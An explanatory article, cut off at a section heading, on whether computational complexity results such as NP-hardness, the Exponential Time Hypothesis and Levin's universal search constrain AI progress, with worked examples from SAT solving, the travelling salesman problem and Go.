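# Computational complexity limits on AI progress: NP-hardness, Legg's prediction theorems and the no-free-lunch theorems

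## The question and the concepts it needs

Computational complexity theory studies how the time or memory a computer needs to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. For many practical problems, such as planning delivery rounds, nobody knows a method that stays fast on every case, and most researchers believe that none exists. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computers, so several writers have concluded that such results also limit how good an AI can become. They argue that if the problems intelligence must solve are provably hard, a better AI will gain little over a worse one except by using more computation.

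Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, has argued along these lines. He wrote that theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will "always be challenging or even impossible" for computers, and he inferred that people who work at the boundary of what computers can do will always have work. The technologist Ramez Naam used a related argument against the prospect of an AI that rapidly improves itself. The essayist Gwern quotes both men in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and disagrees with them. As Gwern reconstructs the argument, most tasks that intelligent agents face belong to hard classes of problem, and agents can solve such problems only at small sizes, so the best agent will solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.

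Arguments of this kind draw on three bodies of theory. Many search problems are NP-hard, which means roughly that a fast method for any one of them would yield fast methods for a huge family of problems that people have tried and failed to solve quickly. Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), proved theorems that link a program's length to the range of patterns it can learn to predict. According to the no-free-lunch theorems of learning and optimisation, no method beats any other on average over all possible problems. These results may force AI progress to come mainly from more computation, or they may leave room for better algorithms, better guesses and more data. The answer depends on what the theorems assume, and first of all on what their terms mean.

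### What a limit can mean

Myhrvold puts "challenging" next to "impossible", but these are different obstacles, and a limit can also be a trade-off, which is neither.

An impossibility is a task that no program can do, whatever its resources. Computer scientists call a problem computable if some program gives the right answer on every input after finitely many steps, and incomputable if no program does. The standard incomputable problem is to determine whether a given program will ever halt. Suppose a program H could always do this. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts, halting if H predicts that D will run forever and running forever if H predicts that D will halt. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. This result rules out only a method that works for every program. Many individual programs can easily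 be shown to halt.

Some problems can be solved but take a very large amount of computation. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare. With 20 cities, the number is about 60 million billion. A program that compares every route will find the shortest one if given enough time, and a better method may reduce the time needed.

A trade-off means that a method can get better on some problems only by getting worse on others. File compression is a simple case. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so a program that lets the user recover the original cannot shorten every file, and if it shortens some, it must lengthen others. Compression is still useful because the files people keep are full of repetition, and the ones that get longer look like noise.

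### How cost grows with size

Complexity theorists describe an algorithm, a precise list of instructions, by how its number of steps grows with the input size n. Reading a list of n items takes about n steps, multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³, and trying every setting of n on–off switches takes 2ⁿ. A machine that performs a billion steps per second would take the following times.

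| n | n steps | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 nanoseconds | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | 40 nanoseconds | 64 microseconds | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 60 nanoseconds | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 100 nanoseconds | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

On a machine a thousand times faster, the algorithm with n steps can handle an input a thousand times larger in one second, and the one with n³ steps an input ten times larger. The algorithm with 2ⁿ steps goes only from 29 switches to 39. The claim that a much more powerful AI would solve only slightly larger problems rests on this arithmetic, which is correct for an algorithm that really needs 2ⁿ steps.

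Growth rates, however, ignore constant factors, which are fixed multiples in the running time that depend on the machine or on how carefully the program was written. They also describe what happens as n grows without limit, whereas a real task often has a fixed size. Gwern points out that chess and Go are hard in the sense Myhrvold means, yet programs play both at superhuman strength. The hardness results for these games concern perfect play on ever larger boards, but a program can beat humans without playing perfectly, and it only has to do so on a board of the usual size.

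### Worst cases and average cases

An instance is one case of a problem, such as one particular map of cities. An algorithm's worst case is the computation it needs on the hardest instance of a given size, and its average case is the average computation it needs over many instances, weighted by how likely each one is.

An algorithm's worst-case running time can be far longer than its typical one. The sorting method Quicksort picks one item from a list, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeats the procedure on both parts. On a typical list the parts are fairly even and the work grows as n log n, so a million items take tens of millions of comparisons. If every item picked is the smallest or largest of those left, the work grows as n² and the same million items take hundreds of billions. Gwern notes that programmers use Quicksort anyway because it is usually faster than merge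 sort, whose worst case is far better. The weakness matters when an attacker can choose the input, because they can stall a server by sending it lists that Quicksort handles badly.

Most of the hardness results cited against AI concern worst cases. They show that hard instances exist, but not how common they are. Complexity theorists are still working on that basic question, as Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes.

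### P, NP and NP-hard problems

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning its worst-case running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Theorists use "polynomial" as a rough formal stand-in for "fast", though a running time of n¹⁰⁰ also qualifies.

NP (short for "nondeterministic polynomial time") is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip through these cities of at most 1,000 kilometres?" belongs to NP, because anyone who has such a trip can show it, and adding up the distances is easy. A no answer may have no short proof. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) illustrates this difference with a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found the tour in March 2003, and anyone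 with the map data could confirm its length of 855,597 units. Researchers did not finish ruling out every shorter tour until fourteen months later, and the full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine.

Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse is true, so that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

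A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Difficulty is compared using reductions, which are fast translations that turn each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If every problem in NP reduces to problem X, a polynomial-time algorithm for X would solve them all in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. NP-hard problems that are themselves in NP are called NP-complete. The best known is 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of n switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition mentions at most three switches, for example "A is on, or B is off, or C is on".

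NP-hardness concerns exact answers to all instances of a problem. It does not apply to heuristics, which are methods that often work well but carry no guarantee for every instance.

### Kolmogorov complexity, prediction and inductive bias

Complexity can also be measured by program length instead of steps. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a tiny K, because the instruction "print 0 a million times" is enough. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million, since there is usually no shorter way to produce it than to copy it out. This can be proved by counting programs. There are so few short ones that fewer than one in a million of all million-bit strings can have a program even 20 bits shorter than themselves. The first million digits of pi look as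 patternless as the coin flips, but a short program computes them, so their K is small.

The exact value of K depends on the programming language, but Legg notes that changing the language changes K by at most a constant that is the same for all objects, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another. K also doesn't depend on running time. An object produced by a fifty-character program has a low K even if the program runs for longer than the age of the universe.

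A predictor is a program that reads a sequence so far and guesses the next symbol. After 010101, a sensible predictor guesses 0. Legg measures predictors by their Kolmogorov complexity, K, and gives them unlimited time, storage and data, so his theorems concern program length rather than running time. He starts from Solomonoff induction, an ideal but incomputable method that considers every program and gives shorter ones more weight.

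Any finite sequence can continue in more than one way, so a predictor has to assume something. Suppose three switches control a lamp, and a learner has seen whether it lights for six of the eight possible settings. Four different rules fit these observations but differ on the other two settings. If the learner prefers one of these rules, perhaps because it is the simplest, that preference cannot have come from the observations alone. The preference is the learner's inductive bias, which is what it assumes beyond its data and determines how it treats cases it has not seen.

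### Compute and algorithmic progress

Compute is the number of operations used to train or run a system. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same result with less compute by using a better method.

Matrix multiplication, the n-by-n task from above and the main operation inside neural networks, is a clear example. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method whose number of steps grows as n to the power 2.81 instead of n³, and later researchers lowered the exponent further. In November 2026 OpenAI claimed a proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, a result that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, called the answer to a central mystery of algorithms. For n = 1,000, going from n³ to n to the power 9/4 would cut a billion steps to fewer than six million if the constant factors were equal, which in practice they are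 not. The claimed theorem includes a lower bound, so if it stands, no future method will improve on that exponent, and any further savings will have to come from constant factors or from matrices with special structure.

### Proofs and conjectures

Lower bounds like that one are rare. Most hardness results show that no fast algorithm exists if some conjecture is true, usually the conjecture that P is not equal to NP. In 2023 Michael Sipser, who spent years trying to prove it, told Quanta Magazine that there was "no road map". Optimism has grown since. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a claimed proof that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Afterwards Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P differs from NP at 96 per cent, and a day later he wrote that he felt a proof was not far off. P versus NP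 itself is still open. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for an answer, discusses claimed solutions to two other prize problems in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), but none to this one.

Conjectures of this kind can fail. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed for 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. In *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability*, Impagliazzo and Paturi (2013) explained that they called it a hypothesis because they were agnostic about its truth. Other researchers derived hundreds of lower bounds from it. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms for 3-SAT whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Outside experts were still examining the work in late November, according to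 Eurasia Review, but many specialists already treat the hypothesis as refuted.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many of the old lower bounds survive almost intact under a weaker but still unproved hypothesis from 1990, which rules out running times such as 2 to the power n^0.99 for 3-SAT. The new algorithms also don't solve anything faster in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's method becomes faster than the best older ones only beyond roughly 2 to the power 8.6 billion variables, a number with more than two billion digits.

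The Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even finding a good approximation is NP-hard for many optimisation problems, may now have been proved. OpenAI released a claimed proof in October 2026, with a certificate that proof-checking software can verify, but Aaronson (2026) remarked the next day that apparently no human had yet understood the proof.

Legg's theorems and the no-free-lunch theorems are fully proven and would hold whether or not P equals NP. Whether they constrain real AI systems depends on how well their premises fit those systems. Legg's theorems concern predictors that succeed on every sequence up to a given complexity, and the no-free-lunch theorems average performance over every conceivable problem with equal weight, including those no one will ever meet.

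## NP-hard search problems in theory and in practice

Timetabling, packing, circuit layout, the travelling-salesman problem and thousands of other practical problems are NP-hard. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability. Since then, researchers have been able to prove a new problem NP-hard by translating 3-SAT into it, without having to show separately that every problem in NP reduces to it.

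### How a reduction carries hardness

In the Independent Set problem, a host has a list of people, knows which pairs dislike each other, and wants to invite m people who all get along. A reduction from 3-SAT starts with m conditions (called clauses) on switches (called variables), such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". For each clause, the reduction creates three people, one for each way of meeting it. In this example they are "A on", "B off" and "C on". The three people from one clause dislike each other, so the host can invite at most one of them. People who contradict each other, such as "A on" and "A off", also dislike each other.

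If some setting of the switches meets every clause, the host can pick from each clause one person who agrees with that setting, which gives m guests who get along. Conversely, m guests who get along must come from m different clauses. No two of them contradict each other, so one setting of the switches agrees with them all and meets every clause. The party is therefore possible exactly when the formula has a solution, and a program that solved every party problem quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The reverse translation, from party problems to 3-SAT formulas, would show only that party problems are no harder than 3-SAT.

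NP-hard problems can differ enormously in how long they take to solve. The lower bound that a translation from 3-SAT gives depends on how much the translation enlarges the instance. Brunner and colleagues give a general rule. If a formula with s variables and clauses in total becomes an instance of size about s to the power b, then a lower bound near 2ˢ for 3-SAT implies a lower bound of roughly 2 to the power N^(1/b) for instances of size N. The party translation has b = 1, because m clauses produce 3m people. For a travelling salesman whose cities are points on a flat map, b is 2, so the hardness results leave room for a method that takes about 2 to the power √N steps. Algorithm designers have found methods whose exponent grows only as √N, which is 50 for 2,500 cities.

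### The exponential time hypothesis

If P is not equal to NP, 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time, but it might take only slightly more. To get sharper lower bounds, researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which there is some fixed c above zero such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT instance with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. Trying every setting of the variables takes about 2^n steps. By 2011, better algorithms had reduced the exponent to about 0.39n, and the hypothesis is consistent with further reductions as long as the coefficient of n does not approach zero.

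The new algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic have a running time of 2 raised to a constant times n · log log n / √(log n), so the factor that multiplies n in the exponent keeps shrinking towards zero, though extremely slowly. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with a small example. Three switches must satisfy two clauses, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on", and five of the eight settings do. Because the clauses share switch 2, a program can't count the settings for each clause separately and multiply. The method replaces switch 2 in the second clause with a blend of (1 − T) parts of switch 2 and T parts of switch 3, where the program chooses T. The count then becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause depends only on switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two pieces, with three good settings and one, and their product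 is 3. From this value and the slope of −2, the program calculates the answer at T = 0, which is 5. For a large formula, the count is a high-degree polynomial in T, which the program reconstructs from a limited number of values of T at which the formula nearly splits.

The constants are enormous. Dias and Lima traced them through the sharper of OpenAI's proofs. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees a gain over trying every setting only when the combined number of variables and clauses takes more than a billion binary digits to write down. Careful tuning seems unlikely to make such methods practical. Majdoddin argues, using a simplified cost model, that a class of algorithms built like Anthropic's gains nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2 to the power 6,000 variables.

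Reductions transfer fast algorithms as well as hardness, and again the size of the instance they produce matters. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT also yields one for Independent Set. But *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples of problems that don't obviously inherit the speed-up, mostly ones whose solution has to form a connected network. The natural way to express connectedness among n points takes about n log n variables, which is enough growth to cancel the speed-up.

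A stronger hypothesis, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, fails along with this one. It says, roughly, that the best possible running time approaches 2ⁿ as clauses get longer. Ryan Williams of MIT, whom Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* quotes, had long publicly doubted it. Brunner and colleagues point out that a version for clauses of unlimited length is still open. Williams is now examining OpenAI's proof with Impagliazzo and Paturi, and according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the three have asked readers not to treat their involvement as certification.

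### What more compute buys

Since the new algorithms help only at input sizes that will never arise in practice, the older exponential ones still determine how long 3-SAT takes in the worst case. The table gives the largest n that can be solved in 10¹⁸ steps and in a thousand times as many, ignoring constant and polynomial factors. A thousand machines, each running a billion steps per second, would take about twelve days to complete 10¹⁸ steps.

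| Steps needed | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps | Largest n with 10²¹ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 59 | 69 |
| 1.307ⁿ | 154 | 180 |
| n³ | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

With a thousandfold increase in compute, the first algorithm can again handle only 10 more variables, and the second can handle 26 more. So for 3-SAT, the claim that a far more powerful AI would solve only slightly larger problems holds for increases in compute.

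It is wrong about algorithms, because going from 2ⁿ to 1.307ⁿ multiplies the number of variables within reach by about 2.6 at any computing budget. Reaching 154 variables by trying every setting would take about 2 × 10²⁸ times the original budget. No hardware programme could supply that, but a few people reached the same number of variables by finding a better algorithm. They could not make the running time polynomial, so even with the better algorithm each further thousandfold increase in the budget adds only another 26 variables.

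Progress on the base of the exponential has also slowed. The proven running time for general 3-SAT fell from 1.3633ⁿ in 1998 to 1.33334ⁿ shortly afterwards and 1.32373ⁿ in 2004, as Hertli (2011) recounts in *3-SAT Faster and Simpler*, which lowers it to 1.30704ⁿ. In *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT*, Jiang and Cai (2026) proved 1.307031578ⁿ for the original version of the same basic method, an improvement in the eighth decimal place over the previous analysis of it. They proved that the algorithm was already slightly faster than previously shown, without changing it, because such figures are only what people can prove about the worst case.

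### Randomised algorithms

Both ideas behind these records use random choices. Uwe Schöning's algorithm starts from a random setting of the variables. While any clause fails, it picks a failing clause and flips one of its three variables at random. If some clause still fails after a number of flips proportional to n, it starts again from a new random setting.

The running time follows from comparing the current assignment with one fixed solution. In a failing clause, at least one of the three variables differs from that solution, so a random flip moves closer to it with probability at least 1/3. A walk that moves closer with probability 1/3 and further away with probability 2/3 will ever close a gap of j variables with probability (1/2)ʲ. The random start gets each variable right half the time, and each wrong variable multiplies the chance of success by 1/2, so each variable contributes an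 average factor of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. One attempt therefore succeeds with probability of about (3/4)ⁿ, and about (4/3)ⁿ attempts are enough.

PPSZ (named after the initials of its four inventors), the method that Jiang and Cai analyse, goes through the variables in random order. Before guessing a variable's value, it checks whether some small group of the remaining clauses already forces one. Each forced variable saves a guess and so halves the work. In a formula with exactly one solution, each variable is forced with a probability of at least about 61 per cent. The method therefore guesses at most about 39 per cent of the n variables on average, which gives a running time of about 2 to the power 0.386n, or 1.307ⁿ.

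A randomised search program that finds no solution has not proved that none exists. Repeating the search can make an error as unlikely as a hardware fault, so this hardly matters for most purposes. The more serious limit is that random choices have lowered the base of the exponential running time, but the running time is still exponential. Brunner and colleagues show that their lower bounds also hold for randomised algorithms under a corresponding hypothesis, and most theorists expect that randomness can't make NP-hard problems easy.

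### Approximate answers

Many users would accept a route slightly longer than the shortest one. If distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct way, a method that Nicos Christofides described in 1976 always finds a tour at most 3/2 times as long as the best. It begins with the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities. This network is no longer than the best tour, because removing one leg from that tour leaves a connecting network. The method then pairs up the cities where an odd number of the chosen roads meet, and joins each pair, keeping the total added length as small as possible. The best tour contains two different ways to pair these cities, so the shortest pairing adds at most half the length of that tour. An even number of roads now meets at every city, so a traveller can follow every road exactly once and return to the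 start. Skipping cities already visited turns this route into a tour without making it longer.

For more than forty years, the best guarantee for a fast travelling salesman algorithm was a tour at most 3/2 times the optimal length, assuming the distances obey the triangle inequality. Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan improved on this in 2020, by less than one part in a billion billion billion. A large gap remains, since known hardness results rule out only guarantees better than about 0.8 per cent above the optimum. Without the triangle inequality, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed ratio unless P equals NP.

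For 3-SAT the boundary is much sharper. In the optimisation version, MAX-3SAT, the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. A clause with three different variables fails for only one of their eight settings, so setting every variable by coin flip satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even for formulas in which all the clauses can hold at once. So unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can do noticeably better than coin flips in the worst case.

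Barriers of this kind rest on reductions like Irit Dinur's, which turns any 3-SAT formula into another in which either all the clauses can hold together or at least a fixed fraction must fail. An algorithm that could tell these two cases apart, even by roughly estimating how many clauses can hold, could solve the original formula. The reduction lengthens the formula only a little, so Brunner and colleagues conclude that under the surviving hypothesis even this rough estimate takes nearly exponential time.

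The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI claims to have proved, would settle exactly how well fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to many other problems. One is Max-Cut, where the task is to divide a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast algorithm from the 1990s guarantees 87.8 per cent of the maximum, and if the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee more unless P equals NP.

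Worst-case guarantees are a poor guide to ordinary performance, though. Christofides' algorithm guarantees a travelling salesman tour at most 50 per cent longer than the optimum, but good heuristics usually come within a few per cent. A more practical limit is that approximate solutions are useless for some tasks. For example, a chip that meets only 99.9 per cent of its logical conditions is faulty.

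### Random formulas and the hardest region

One way to look for hard instances is to generate clauses at random. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque did this for 3-SAT and ran a standard backtracking program on the resulting formulas. Its running time depended mainly on the ratio of clauses to variables. The program was fast when this ratio was low, fairly fast when it was high, and slowest in between, at around 4.3. Later work puts the critical ratio near 4.27.

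At the same ratio, the formulas switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. A rough count shows why. Each random clause rules out an eighth of all settings, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ · (7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. With 100 variables and 300 clauses, that is about five trillion, and a search soon finds one. With 600 clauses, the average is about 0.00002, and a search reaches contradictions after a few choices, so it can abandon each branch early. Near the critical ratio, solutions are rare or absent, but many settings satisfy almost every clause, and a program may have to make dozens of choices before it can detect a mistake.

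The switch comes earlier than the 5.19 clauses per variable that this count gives, where the average number of solutions falls below one, because a minority of formulas with very many solutions pulls the average up. Formulas with 100 variables and 427 clauses have some 220,000 solutions on average, but about half of them have none.

Far from the critical ratio, a program that guesses "yes" or "no" from the number of clauses alone will almost always be right. Proving a "no" is much harder. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that for random formulas with any fixed ratio well above the threshold, proofs in the logical system most solvers use grow exponentially with n. At the threshold itself, *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* gives a randomised algorithm for random formulas with long clauses. It still takes exponential time, but less than any method known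 at the time needed in the worst case. Typical instances are often easier than the worst ones, but whether they are easy depends on their source.

### How solvers learn from conflicts

Formulas from engineering differ greatly from random ones. An engineer can verify a chip or plan a sequence of actions by translating the task into satisfiability, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that such formulas can have millions of variables and clauses. Solvers often handle them, although the worst-case limit in the table above is under 200 variables.

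Most of these programs are conflict-driven solvers, a design from the 1990s. Suppose a formula contains, among many others, these three clauses:

- A is off, or C is on.
- C is off, or E is off, or F is on.
- A is off, or E is off, or F is off.

The solver first chooses to turn A on, and the first clause then forces C on. It then chooses to turn on B and D, which forces no other variables. When it chooses to turn E on, the second clause forces F on and the third forces F off, which is a contradiction.

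A plain backtracking program would now try E off. Later, after changing D or B, it would try E on again and run into the same contradiction. A conflict-driven solver looks for the cause of the contradiction. F had to be on because of C and E, it had to be off because of A and E, and C was on only because of A. So A and E can't both be on, whatever B and D are. The solver adds the clause "A is off, or E is off", jumps back past the choices of D and B to the point where it had chosen only A, and sets E off. A two-variable clause rules out a quarter of all settings, and the solver found this one from a single failed attempt. Real solvers learn thousands of clauses per second, discard those that prove useless, and concentrate on variables that have appeared in recent conflicts. These refinements brought large speed-ups over the decades.

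Learning helps because engineered formulas have structure. In the simplest case, the formula splits into separate parts. Dias and Lima give the example of 100 switches in two teams of 50, where every clause involves only one team. A program can then solve each team separately and try 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 500 trillion times fewer. Other formulas have a small set of variables whose values make the rest easy to solve, which Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman called a backdoor in 2003. If 20 out of 10,000 variables form a known backdoor, about a million easy computations are enough.

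Conflict-driven solvers have a provable weakness, however. Every clause they learn follows from earlier ones by a simple rule called resolution. In 1985 Armin Haken studied formulas that encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit in n holes with at most one pigeon in each. The claim is clearly false, but Haken proved that refuting it by resolution takes exponentially many steps. Short proofs exist for a solver that can also reason about sums, so changing the solver's rules of inference removes the difficulty, while adding compute does not.

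The post *10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do, because one can exploit a regularity in the particular instance or avoid having to solve the problem. A commenter asks whether combinatorial explosion might still be a soft limit on intelligence. The reply points out that people design engines and processors, which would be hopeless if they had to try every possible design. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that NP-hardness makes engineering impossible, but the original claim is too strong. Some instances have no structure that anyone can find, and according to lecture notes from MIT, practical formulas do sometimes take solvers exponential time. Designers of ciphers produce hard instances on purpose, and the post concedes that some ciphers will probably resist even a superintelligence.

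### Records for the travelling salesman

The travelling-salesman problem provides the clearest measurements, because researchers publish both tours and proofs that no shorter tour exists. The largest exact solution that *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites covers 85,900 cities, which are positions that a laser had to visit to make a computer chip. The team that solved it in 2006 used about 136 years of processor time. The classic algorithm with a worst-case guarantee takes about 2ⁿ steps, which for n = 85,900 is a number with more than 25,000 digits.

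The programs behind these records avoid most of the search by solving an easier problem first. They let the salesman use fractions of roads, such as half of one and half of another, as long as the fractions at each city add up to two. Fast linear programming methods find the shortest fractional tour, whose length is a lower bound because no real tour can be shorter. The program then looks for a constraint that every real tour satisfies but the fractional one violates, adds it, and solves the problem again, which raises the lower bound. When the bound reaches the length of a known tour, that tour is optimal. If the bound stops rising before then, the program splits the problem into two cases, one with a certain road and one without it, and continues with each.

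Researchers can use the same lower bounds to judge how good a tour is when nobody knows the best one. The World Tour instance has 1,904,711 cities, and by 2007 researchers had found a tour within 0.0474 per cent of the optimum. Closing the remaining gap could take far more computation than all the work up to that point.

In 2025 William Cook and colleagues announced the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, with a proof that it is optimal. The tour has slightly fewer stops than the 2006 chip instance, but the number of stops is a poor guide to difficulty. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong designed maps with only 200 points on which Concorde, the leading exact solver, ran for several days, more than a million times longer than on an ordinary instance of that size. NP-hardness gives no reason to expect such maps among a delivery company's routes.

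### Perfect play and winning play in Go

Go is harder than any of these problems in a precise sense. The problem is to determine whether the player to move can force a win from a given position on an n-by-n board. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that this problem is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese-style rules, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Some problems solvable in exponential time provably cannot be solved in polynomial time, so no polynomial-time algorithm for this version of Go can exist, whether or not P equals NP. The exact complexity is unsettled under rules that forbid any earlier position from recurring.

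AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, nevertheless beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. It used neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and it searched only a minute part of the possible continuations. Its play was nowhere near perfect, but a program doesn't need perfect play to be far better than every human. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

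Imperfect play leaves weaknesses that an opponent can look for. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacking program was otherwise a poor player and lost to amateurs. It had learned to steer the game into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged, and human experts were able to copy the method. Similarly, an attacker who chooses quicksort's input can make it run slowly.

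### Where P versus NP stands

Unlike the theorem on Go, the hardness of 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem still depends on the unproved conjecture that P differs from NP. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not settle that conjecture. A polynomial running time is 2 raised to a multiple of log n. For a million variables, log n is about 20. The exponent of the new algorithms is still almost proportional to n itself, so they would have to become vastly faster before they cast doubt on the conjecture.

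The mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 also leave the question open. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* counts 722 manuscripts and lists theoretical computer science among their subjects. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that the open Millennium Prize problems remained open, apart from the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI had claimed to solve the month before. The most closely related manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. If the proof is correct, a certain approximation problem is as hard as 3-SAT, but it is still unknown how hard 3-SAT is.

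Work on lower bounds in algebra has moved quickly since then. A standard test case is the permanent, a sum of products over all the ways to pick one entry from each row and column of an n-by-n table. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, gives a new lower bound of order n⁴/log n on the size of arithmetic formulas that compute the permanent. This is still less than n⁴, a fixed power of n. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI claimed proofs that VP differs from VNP, which would show that no fixed power of n is enough, even for arithmetic circuits, which are more general than formulas. These proofs would apply only to computations that use additions and multiplications. A program for 3-SAT can manipulate individual bits in any way, and no one has yet proved a comparable bound for such programs.

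## Universal search and what a good guess saves

Nobody knows how hard 3-SAT is, but computer scientists have a method for solving satisfiable formulas that no other program can beat by more than a constant factor. In 1973 Leonid Levin stated in a two-page paper that such a method exists for problems whose answers are quick to check. *The New AI* describes the procedure and notes that many books on search algorithms omit it. The omission is understandable, because the constant factor is so large that the plain method is useless for all but tiny problems. The factor is that large because the method searches without guidance, so its size also measures how much guidance can help.

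### Running every program at once

Suppose two programs solve the same problem and nobody can tell which will be faster. Running them in turns and stopping at the first answer takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, introduces universal search with this case and then extends it to all possible programs. There are infinitely many of them, so they can't all get equal shares of the computer's time. Instead, a program whose code is l bits long gets a share of 2⁻ˡ, the same weighting by shortness that Solomonoff induction uses for prediction. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The shares add up to at most 1 if no program's code is the beginning of another's.

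Most of these programs print nonsense or run forever, so Levin's method checks every output until one passes. To factor a large number, for example, it multiplies the factors a program prints and compares the product with the original number.

An ordinary computer can do this in phases. In phase i it runs every program shorter than i bits, one after another. A program of l bits gets 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps, including the steps for checking its output. In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and an 8-bit program gets 4. If no output passes the check, phase 11 restarts every program with twice as many steps.

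Suppose that some program of l bits finds and checks a right answer in t steps. The search then ends no later than the first phase in which 2ⁱ is at least 2ˡ · t. Because this is the first such phase, 2ⁱ is less than 2 · 2ˡ · t. The phase takes at most 2ⁱ steps, because the shares add up to at most 1. Each phase may last twice as long as the one before, so all the earlier phases together take fewer than 2ⁱ steps. The whole search therefore takes fewer than 4 · 2ˡ · t steps. If the programs really run side by side, the bound is 2ˡ · t, the form given in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002).

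The factor 2ˡ depends on the program, not the instance. If P equals NP, some program finds solutions to satisfiable 3-SAT formulas in polynomial time, and so does Levin's search, although nobody knows which program it relies on. If a formula has no solution, no output passes the check, so the search never stops. Hutter therefore lists the yes-or-no version of satisfiability among the problems the method does not cover.

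A 10-kilobyte program, which is small for a modern solver, has 80,000 bits, so 2ˡ has more than 24,000 digits.

The logarithm of the search time is roughly l + log₂ t, so an extra bit of code lengthens the search as much as doubling the program's running time. This favours short, slow programs over long, fast ones. Suppose a 500-bit program can try every setting of n variables, and the 1.307ⁿ method from the previous section needs 2,000 bits. Levin's search gains nothing from the better method until the formula has about 2,400 variables, and by then the search takes about 2²⁹⁰⁰ steps with either program.

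### Searching for proofs instead of answers

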